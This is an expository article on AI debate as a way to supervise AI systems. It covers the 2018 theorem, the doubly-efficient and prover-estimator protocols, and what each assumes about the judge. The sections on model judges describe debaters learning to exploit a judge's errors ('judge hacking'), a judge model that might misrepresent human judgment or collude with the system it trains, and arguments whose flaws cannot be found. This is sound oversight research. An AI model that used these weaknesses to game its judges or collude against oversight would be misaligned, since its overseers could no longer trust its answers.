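# Whether the theoretical guarantees of AI debate survive when a model replaces the human judge

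## What is AI debate, and what did its first theorem assume about the judge?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge decides which wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. The judge is a person in their proposal, an algorithm that never errs in the theorem, and another AI model in most experiments since 2018. How far the theorem applies to training with a model judge therefore depends on what it requires of a judge.

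### Supervising answers that are too hard to check

For some tasks, a person can show an AI system what to do, for instance by labelling photographs. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can tell a good performance from a bad one. Human feedback works as a training signal in both cases, but not when the person can neither perform the task nor assess the result. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. Researchers now call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

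One remedy is to have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. But a person may be unable to judge the alleged flaw, so somebody has to find flaws in the criticism, and then in the criticism of the criticism. Debate turns this regress into a game between two evenly matched systems:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
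3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

A single model can play both parts and improve by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in Go and chess. The debate serves to train the model, so once training is over, the system can stop after step 2 and just give its answer.

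Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Each debater gives only the reply that most weakens the other's case, so the debate follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments. If both players are strong, the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice who cannot assess a professional's move in Go can still count the score when the game ends.

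The method rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, when neither could do better by changing strategy alone, and that self-play can find such an equilibrium. The theorem gives an exact result for an idealised judge, but it does not establish this for human judges.

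### The theorem

Complexity theorists group yes-or-no questions into classes. P contains the questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions where an algorithm can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. For example, finding values that make a long logical formula true may be very hard, but checking proposed values is quick. PSPACE contains the questions an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

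For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads a statement and outputs true or false. On its own, H can answer questions *q* in P. If an AI system first supplies evidence *x*, H can answer questions in NP, where the answer is yes if there exists an *x* that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent then replies with *y*, the answer is yes if the first system has some *x* that H accepts whatever the reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can answer any question in PSPACE.

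Theorem 1 of the paper shows that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, solves the problem. The proof uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …, followed by a polynomial-time test H. If H is the judge, and Alice fills in the "there exists" slots while Bob fills in the "for all" slots, then Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the true answer is yes.

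In the theorem, the judge H is chosen to fit the problem. The theorem does not show that debates in front of a given judge, such as a particular person or language model, end in the truth. With a different H, the game still has a winner under optimal play, but the winner may be right about some other question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) includes this dependence on the judge in its definitions. Every valid judging rule determines exactly one set of "correct" answers, which are those that a debater can defend under that rule against all replies.

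Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies only, since they did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They concluded from the theorem that, at least in theory, the models and the training, rather than the supervision, would limit the method.

### Counting primes

Through debate, a weak judge can settle questions it could not answer alone, such as how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Testing whether one number is prime is quick, but there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to *n* bits. Even with the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of, the number of steps grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/2.

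Their debate works by repeated halving. For example, there are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must also say how many are in each half, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. Because the total is false, at least one of the two figures is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half, and the process repeats on smaller and smaller ranges.

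| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | neither is prime | 9 |

The judge now only has to check whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. Bob would have traced the extra prime to a single number wherever she had hidden it. If she had said six and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Sixteen numbers take four splits and 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take a hundred, but the judge would still do only some addition and one primality test.

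Bob's job is much harder than the judge's because he needs the true counts to know which half is false. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power to find these counts. Later protocols drop this assumption. One lets an honest debater win with a polynomial amount of computation, and another deals with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

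### Verifier and oracle

The judge in the prime debate enforces the rules, by checking that Alice's figures add up and that she splits the range Bob picked, and also answers the question left at the end. In Theorem 1, H does both jobs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) separates them. The verifier is an algorithm that reads the debate and applies the rules. It can send short questions to the oracle, a black box that answers yes or no. The oracle represents human judgment and any other outside feedback, such as search results or camera readings. The small questions that reach the oracle at the end of a debate are called leaf questions.

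Ordinary code can do the verifier's job without weakening any guarantee. In the example about primes, code could do the oracle's job too, but most questions that matter for AI safety can't be settled by a check like a primality test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a language model drafting a contract, where whether a passage is correct depends on how people read it. They specify that during training, human raters answer the verifier's questions, while the debaters rely on their own learned predictions of what a rater would say. A model judge that answers leaf questions therefore takes over the only role the theory gave to people.

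The same paper gives exact definitions of a debate protocol's two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that when a claim is true, the debater arguing for it convinces the verifier with probability at least *c*, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that when a claim is false, nobody can convince the verifier of it with probability greater than *s* against an honest opponent. The definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it, and it lets the dishonest debater use unlimited computation. With a deterministic judge, as in Theorem 1, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this case by saying that the honest side "can always force the correct outcome" against any strategy of the dishonest side.

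### What the theorem takes for granted

Theorem 1 models the judge as a mathematical function, which gives it properties that a person or a trained model may lack. It applies the rules every time and has no preference about who wins that could lead it to misreport. It stays the same while the debaters practise against it, so a winning strategy keeps working. It also answers the last question correctly, whichever question the debaters have steered it to. In their plans for future work, Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the theory models judges as "limited but free of error".

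A single wrong answer from the judge can break the theorem's guarantee. Suppose the judge in the prime debate believes that 9 is prime. Alice can falsely claim seven primes, assign the extra one to 9 and win, so soundness fails. If she honestly claims six, Bob can lead the debate to 9 and she loses, so completeness fails too.

Repeating the debate and taking a majority vote helps when the judge's mistakes are random. For example, if the judge gets a question wrong one time in ten, the majority verdict over several runs will nearly always be right. More runs don't help if the judge gives the same wrong answer to the question every time.

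Later theory makes the outcome of a debate depend even more on the judge's answer. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have one debater write out an entire calculation while the other points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For a calculation made of a million elementary logical operations, the judge has to read at most 23 bits. This takes very little human time, but it also means that a mistake about those few bits decides the whole debate.

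Irving and colleagues inferred from the theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. They left open whether people are above that threshold. One of their main worries was belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They listed possible remedies, including taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and teaching people to judge better.

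Lechner and colleagues point out that most analyses of debate assume the debaters already know how the judge behaves. In training, debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, and they may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. Lechner and colleagues modelled debate as a learning problem and constructed cases where the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes in total if every verdict is correct, but where *k* corrupted verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, *k* corrupted labels add only about *k* mistakes plus smaller terms. The result for debate is a worst case, and typical tasks may be easier, but it rules out any general guarantee that a judge who is right 99% of the time will produce debaters who are right about as often.

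### A model judge from the start

In the 2018 paper's one experiment with measured results, the judge was a neural network. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset using only a few nonzero pixels chosen at random. It reached 59.4% accuracy with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They then stopped training the classifier and used it as the judge. Two debaters, who could see the full image, argued for different digits, one true and one false. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. The winner was the debater whose digit the classifier scored higher at the end.

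The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Part of that gain comes from a rule that made the liar commit to one false digit at the start. When the liar did not have to commit, and any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These figures are fairer to compare with the 59.4% and 48.2% for random pixels, because in both cases the classifier chooses among all ten digits. Honesty still has an advantage on that comparison, but a smaller one.

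The debaters in this experiment were search procedures with full access to the judge, and they tried 10,000 continuations before each move. Their play was therefore close to the optimal play in the theorem, but the judge made mistakes. On random pixels, the classifier's errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits, whereas the lies that won debates clustered on 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was especially easy. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters may reveal only nonzero pixels, which stops an honest debater from showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Whatever the cause, the search had found this judge's weaknesses. Later writers use the term "judge hacking" for debaters learning to win by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right.

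People judged a second game, in which human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. The researchers reported that lying was extremely difficult, but they played informally and gave no figures. OpenAI treated the classifier as a temporary stand-in, writing in its announcement that the judges "should eventually be humans (or models trained from sparse human judgements)".

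The words in brackets refer to a proposal in the paper itself. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggested training a reward predictor, a model that learns from human verdicts to predict how a person would judge a debate, and letting it judge most of the debates. They argued that the predictor does not need to be as smart as the debaters, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. To check the predictor, they proposed showing the same debates to it and to a person and comparing the verdicts. This measures agreement only on the sampled debates, and debaters who train against the predictor may drift towards debates outside that sample.

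### Kinds of model judge

The 2018 proposal kept people as the source of the verdicts and used a model to extend those verdicts to more debates. Researchers have since used the term "judge" more loosely. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as "either a human or a weaker model", and the weaker model need not have learned from human verdicts on debates. Three kinds of model judge recur in the research, and each differs from the theorem's judge in a different way.

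A judge model trained to imitate human verdicts is closest to the reward predictor. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo further on verdicts that people had given in earlier debate experiments, because the unmodified model was overconfident and too agreeable. When a single adviser argued for an answer unopposed, the model sided with the adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, separate the error of human judgment about the world from the error of the simulated judge about human judgment, and ask for a bound on each. Their chief concern about the simulation is that a capable judge model might misrepresent human judgment on purpose, possibly in collusion with the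 system in training, which the function H in the theorem cannot do.

Like the theorem's judge, a frozen weaker model stays the same while the debaters train. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge debates about mathematics problems, in which one stronger Gemini model played both sides. This setup imitates a future in which each generation of models supervises the training of the next. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The stronger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. For each debate, the researchers averaged eight sampled verdicts, which reduces random error but not systematic error.

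The judge can also be a copy of the debater. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a small Gemma model wrote eight competing arguments about a moral dilemma and then compared them in pairs, and its own preferences supplied the reward. This was a tournament of arguments rather than a two-sided debate, but the writer and judge shared the same weights, so every training step changed both. The researchers tested the judge before and after training on pairs of arguments that people had already rated. Where both versions had a stable preference, each agreed with the human ratings about 82% of the time. But the share of pairs on which the judge had no stable preference, mostly because its choice flipped when the two arguments swapped places, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

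## What does doubly-efficient debate ask of the judge?

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on how much an honest debater may have to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an honest language model might therefore have to search through every possible solution to win. A liar who needed less computation could then win in practice, even though, by the theorem, honesty wins under optimal play.

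The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate limits the honest debater's computation and counts the judge's work more strictly. The 2018 theorem allows the judge any polynomial amount of work, which is a loose standard when the work consists of asking people. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which explains the paper, gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted New York State laws. A few key phrases in them gave him enormous power without the knowledge of the legislators who voted for them. To catch a model doing the same, legal experts would have to check every line of a draft, and that would produce the training signal for only one example. The revised theory therefore counts the questions that go to people, with the goal of keeping their number fixed however long the task is.

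### The definition

In the revised theory, debater A argues that a program M outputs yes on an input *x*, and debater B argues that it outputs no. M stands for a set of instructions in natural language, and any step can be a yes-or-no query to the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgment, so that step is an oracle query.

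Three quantities describe a debate protocol: P_time, the computing time the honest debater needs; V_time, the verifier's computing time; and *q*, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle. The protocol must also satisfy completeness and soundness. The paper formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie by limiting only the honest debater's computing time. A protocol therefore meets the definition only if an honest debater limited to P_time beats a liar with unlimited computing time.

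A protocol is doubly efficient when both the honest debater and the verifier can run it with limited computation. The honest debater must run in polynomial time. The verifier's running time may grow at most linearly with the length of the input and of a single oracle query, and the number of queries should ideally stay constant. The term comes from earlier work on delegated computation, where a client has an untrusted server run a program and wants to check the result with much less work than running the program would take.

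### Checking a single step

The simplest protocol has three moves:

1. A writes out a full transcript of M's run, including a predicted answer to every oracle query.
2. B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, using only the earlier entries on which it depends. If the step is an oracle query, the verifier puts the question to the oracle. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it is not.

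An honest A wins because every step of a true transcript passes the check. If A's final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B finds such a step by running M itself. The verifier makes at most one query, however many times M consulted the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later derived the 23-bit figure for a debate of this form.

The verifier doesn't read the whole transcript, so the protocol has to stop A from changing an entry once B has objected to it. It uses cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020. The verifier and the debaters can question separate copies of A that cannot communicate with each other. A copy that doesn't know which step is in dispute cannot adjust its answer to suit the dispute. If A is a language model, removing the earlier messages from its context and asking again is enough.

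Theorem 5.1 of the paper does not use cross-examination. It covers any computation that uses *T* steps and an amount *S* of memory, and it assumes an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. The bounds are (O(*T* log *T*), O(*S* log *T*), O(1)), where O(*T* log *T*) means at most a fixed multiple of *T* log *T* and O(1) means a fixed number. The honest side always wins, and arguing honestly takes only slightly more computation than solving the problem.

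The proof uses repeated halving, as in the debate about primes. A states the complete contents of M's memory halfway through the run. B says which half contains an error, A states the memory at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until one step remains. For a million steps, this takes twenty rounds, and the verifier checks the last step with at most one query. The verifier also has to check that each of the twenty memory states is valid, so its work grows with *S* and could be large if M's memory holds many scientific articles. The transcript protocol avoids this growth because its bounds, in Theorem 5.3, contain the length of one oracle query instead of *S*.

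Both theorems assume a given set of instructions, but the paper extends them to cases where A must first come up with a solution. For instance, A might propose and justify its own plan for the caffeine review, and the debate would then be about a program that checks the plan and carries it out. The honest debater's time limit covers checking the solution but not finding it. The extended results apply to any problem whose solutions people could verify by going through a long argument step by step.

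They do not help when that argument is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that people could in principle check any computation if someone broke it into small enough steps, and that the number of steps would grow only polynomially. But squaring the number of steps, for example, turns a million into a trillion. Letting the debaters explore such an argument without writing it out leads to the problem of obfuscated arguments, which the later prover-estimator debate protocol tries to solve.

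### Predicted answers and real answers

In the mathematics, A, B and the verifier all consult the same oracle, but in training, people answer only the verifier's questions, and the debaters predict how people would answer theirs. The theory assumes that these predictions are accurate, but not that the debaters report them truthfully. In the caffeine example, A might predict raters' opinions of a thousand studies, while the raters would look at one study at most. The predictions take no human time, so the human effort a debate requires depends only on how many questions the verifier asks.

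Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that using actual people is "necessary for assurance purposes", because trained models should make decisions that actual people would agree with. Training with a model as the oracle therefore departs from their setup, and what the theorems still prove in that case is a separate question.

The guarantee also depends on the debaters predicting the oracle correctly. Suppose A expects raters to call a study flawed, and the raters disagree. B can win by pointing to that entry, even though A was trying to tell the truth. The paper acknowledges that AI systems may be unable to predict the oracle accurately on every question. It leaves open whether the results would hold if the debaters had only an approximate copy of the oracle.

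Even with perfect predictions, "correct" in these theorems means only the answer M would give if the oracle answered all its questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the aim as giving models the same incentives that unlimited human judgment would give them. If raters share a mistaken belief about statistics, the mistake becomes part of the correct answer. In the debate about primes, if the oracle called 9 a prime, the correct count from 1 to 16 would be seven by this definition, although the true count is six. The theorem would still hold, and the debater who claimed seven would count as honest.

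Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using human raters only during training. Afterwards, A and B would keep debating without them, and users would trust A's output as long as B raised no objection. Under the 2018 proposal, a trained system could give its answer without a debate.

### An oracle whose answers vary

Two people may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Section 6 of the paper allows for this by making the oracle stochastic. Each question *z* has a fixed probability of receiving a yes, and each time it is asked, the answer is drawn independently with that probability, as if a rater were picked at random for each query. M's output is then random too. M must output yes with probability above 2/3 if the true answer is yes, and below 1/3 if it is no.

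In a long computation, small errors in these probabilities can add up. An error of about 1/*T* at each of *T* steps may be too small to notice anywhere, but the combined effect can reverse the result. The paper therefore adds a condition, which it calls being *K*-Lipschitz. Write M(*x*; O) for M's output on *x* when the oracle O answers its questions. M is *K*-Lipschitz at O if, for every input *x* and every other oracle O′,

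|P[M(*x*; O) = yes] − P[M(*x*; O′) = yes]| < *K* · δ,

where δ is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of saying yes to any single question. In other words, if no probability moves by more than δ, the probability of the final result moves by less than *K* times δ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition by comparing an average with a check of whether a count is odd or even. Suppose M asks a question of 100 people who are all certain to answer no. Now suppose each has a 1% chance of answering yes instead.

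- If M picks one person at random and reports that person's answer, the probability of a yes rises from 0 to 1%. The result has moved exactly as much as the individual answers, so any *K* above 1 will do.
- If M reports whether the number of yes answers is odd, the probability of a yes rises from 0 to (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 43%. A change of one percentage point in each answer has made the result close to a coin toss.

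They argue that a computation of the second kind is hardly worth running on human answers, because nobody can measure people's opinions precisely enough to make the result meaningful. Every computation satisfies the condition for some *K*, but in the worst case *K* grows in proportion to *T*.

In the protocol for a random oracle, A and B go through the computation one step at a time, and at each step A states a probability that the next entry in the transcript is a yes. The two debaters then draw the entry jointly, so that A can't pick whichever outcome suits it. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep the fractional part. If the result is no larger than A's stated probability, the entry is a yes. As long as one debater picks its number at random, the other can't bias the draw.

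B may stop the debate at any step by objecting to A's stated probability. The verifier then asks the oracle that question many times and compares the share of yes answers with A's probability. If B never objects, the last entry in the transcript decides the debate, and the verifier doesn't query the oracle.

In the caffeine review, A might leave out a study and state that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The debaters are therefore competing to predict how the raters' opinions are distributed. A's honest answer is 75% whenever 75% of raters would see a flaw, even if the study doesn't have one.

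By Theorem 6.2, this protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5 for every *K*-Lipschitz computation. The honest side therefore wins at least 60% of debates against any opponent, and a majority vote over 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time. The table gives the bounds of all three theorems, where *l* is the length of an oracle query.

| Theorem | Oracle | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Oracle queries |
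|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1, halving | fixed answers | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 5.3, full transcript with cross-examination | fixed answers | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 6.2, step by step with cross-examination | random answers | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

The *K*-Lipschitz condition limits what a liar can gain from many small lies. A may be able to misstate each probability slightly without B or the verifier noticing, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the protocol's precision so that only misstatements smaller than 1/(150*K*) can go unnoticed. By the condition, these together move the final probability by less than 1/150. The proof also allows for unlucky samples, which weakens the original bounds of 2/3 and 1/3 to 3/5 and 2/5.

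This precision requires millions of human answers. When B objects, the verifier draws 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up, and accepts A's figure if it is within 1/(4*d*) of the result. A single question therefore needs about 20 million answers when *K* = 1 and about 80 million when *K* = 2. Even at *K* = 1, the verifier would accept A's 75% only if the raters' share fell between 74.83% and 75.17%. Under the theorem, the number of answers need not grow with the length of the computation, provided *K* stays fixed. If *K* grows as fast as the square root of *T*, the number of answers grows as fast as *T*.

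The theorem also requires the answers to be independent and each question's probability to stay the same throughout, so it deals only with random error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the oracle "likely to be flawed" in practice, partly because developers usually train reward models to approximate human judgment from a limited number of samples. They describe Theorem 6.2 as only a partial answer. They leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some set of questions, either an arbitrary set of limited size or a randomly chosen one. Their slides on the paper also list as future work the danger that debaters will exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

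The repository *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked proof of the random-oracle theorem, written in the programming language Lean 4. It differs from the paper's proof in some details. For example, it measures time only by the number of oracle queries and takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of the debaters. It also uses different constants, which the paper tells readers to trust over its own. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The Lean proof rules out errors in the reasoning from its assumptions, but it can't show that human raters behave like the oracle.

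### Why a black box calls for a second debater

Two earlier results in complexity theory let a weak verifier check hard computations with only one prover. Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning a single, possibly dishonest, prover. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite the solution to an NP problem so that a verifier who reads just three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of detecting an error. If these results applied to human judgment, debate would have less need for a second debater. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that both results are false for computations that consult a black box.

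Shamir's proof translates the whole computation into polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. This requires a formula for every step. A black box has no known formula and can be evaluated only on the inputs it was built for. For example, a person can judge whether a contract clause is fair, but that judgment isn't defined at a random point of a polynomial.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proves that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, meaning with probability 1 if coin flips decide the oracle's answers. The proof uses the problem of whether the oracle answers yes to an odd or an even number of the *n*-bit questions. A program with little memory can solve this by asking all 2ⁿ questions in turn, but a polynomial-time verifier can ask only a tiny share of them. Changing a single answer changes whether the count is odd or even,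 and the verifier will probably never ask the question whose answer changed. With *n* = 30, a verifier that asks a thousand questions has about a one-in-a-million chance of asking any particular one. A prover that convinces the verifier in the odd case can therefore usually convince it in the even case too. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a similar result for succinct arguments, which are very short proofs of long computations. They don't exist for computations that query a random oracle, even if the verifier only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power.

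With a second debater, the odd-or-even problem can be solved by repeatedly halving the set of questions. In each round, A says whether each half contains an odd or even number of yes answers, and B picks the half where A is wrong. After *n* rounds, one question remains for the oracle. B's choices lead the verifier to the changed answer, so the verifier doesn't have to find it. This works only if the oracle's answers are fixed. With a random oracle, *K* for this problem is about as large as the number of questions, so the bound in Theorem 6.2 exceeds the work of asking every question.

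However, a second debater is not always necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and they construct single-prover protocols for two special cases. In the first, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and one query is enough. In the second, the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, a 700 to 300 majority vote among 1,000 people is robust because changing ten answers would not change the result.

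For robust computations, the verifier can check a sample of the answers that the prover reports. To change the result, the prover would have to falsify at least a fraction ε of the answers, and the sample would probably catch that. The prover must also show that the questions it reports are the ones that arise in the computation. If the prover's computing power is limited, about 1/ε queries are enough, or on the order of a hundred when ε is 1%.

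Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the *K*-Lipschitz condition similarly, but that condition concerns small shifts in all the probabilities rather than arbitrary changes to a few answers. The odd-or-even count is not robust, so it still needs the second debater.

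## What does prover-estimator debate ask of the judge?

Doubly-efficient debate requires somebody to write out the whole argument. A recursive debate, such as the 2018 debate about primes, avoids this because the debaters split only the disputed claim into subclaims at each step. But when neither debater has enough computing power to find the false subclaim, recursive debate fails even with a perfect judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of recursive debate to deal with this case.

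### Flaws that nobody can find

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number *x* that is the product of two large random primes. A standard test quickly shows that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

Suppose Alice claims that a composite number *x* is prime. She might split the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and say that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten statements must be false. Both debaters know this because both can run a primality test, but Bob would have to factor *x* to know which statement it is. If he guesses, and each range is equally likely, his chance of being right is one in ten, and after *d* rounds of splitting it is one in 10ᵈ. The judge only has to check a single division at the end, so a better judge would not help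 Bob.

Barnes and Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in 2020. They did not expect the example about primes to cause trouble in practice, because Bob might persuade the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could pick a relevant subclaim that would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong, argue for it, and repeat. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that twenty of them are all true is about one in a million, so the debater almost certainly has some false premises to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

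Honest arguments in these debates were also long, and an error at any of many steps could undermine them. A judge who checked one step would nearly always find it correct, whether the argument was honest or dishonest. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf question to favour the right side, and they thought this was probably too much to expect.

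### The protocol, round by round

In prover-estimator debate, Bob is the estimator. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and she has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

Before the first round, Alice answers the question and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, on average proportional to the probability that Bob gives her answer. Each round then has five steps:

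1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims. An agreed rule determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can make them depend on one another, for instance by saying that exactly one of the ten is false.
4. The verifier draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities, applies the rule, and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she named and loses if it is in the other direction.
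5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, the oracle answers the remaining claim, and its answer replaces the random draw. The earlier rounds only compare Bob's probabilities with each other, so each debate asks the oracle only one question. If that question needs evidence from Alice, a copy of her that has not seen the debate supplies it, as in cross-examination.

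In the primes example, Bob knows that Alice's claim is false and gives it a probability of zero. For the ten ranges, he says that exactly one statement is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with his first, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

Now suppose Alice picks a range and the oracle can check it at once. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. Saying 90% is too high also averages zero. She can gain on average only if she knows which range contains the factor. Neither debater has found the flaw, but Alice gains nothing by hiding it.

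### Stability and provability

Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten of her statements are true and the claim depends on every one of them. Bob can still say that exactly one is false, which implies that the true claim is certainly false, although his probability for each statement is off by only ten percentage points.

The theorems protect the honest prover only if her arguments are stable. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's marginal probability for every subclaim is within δ of the truth, the resulting probability for the main claim is within ρδ of the truth. His marginal probability for a subclaim is the probability he gives it after averaging over all the ways the other subclaims might turn out.

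For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of twelve studies show that it works, and eight do. At least two of the eight must be wrong to overturn the conclusion. Bob can divide the eight into four pairs and give each pair a 1% chance of being the pair that is wrong. Each study then has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion has a 4% chance. He can't raise the 4% without raising the 1%, so ρ is 4. If all twelve studies agreed, ρ would be 2.

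If an argument needs every subclaim to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims. Repeated halving has this form, since both halves of a computation must be correct, and so do many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for less exact ones, such as conclusions drawn from noisy experiments.

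According to the July 2026 version, the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error that came from the definition of stability. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities, so Bob's probability for each study had to be close to the truth whatever the answers about the previous studies. This almost rules out errors that occur together. In the drug example, if each conditional probability is off by at most one percentage point, the conclusion has at most about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, which allow errors to come in pairs, and the chance rises to 4%.

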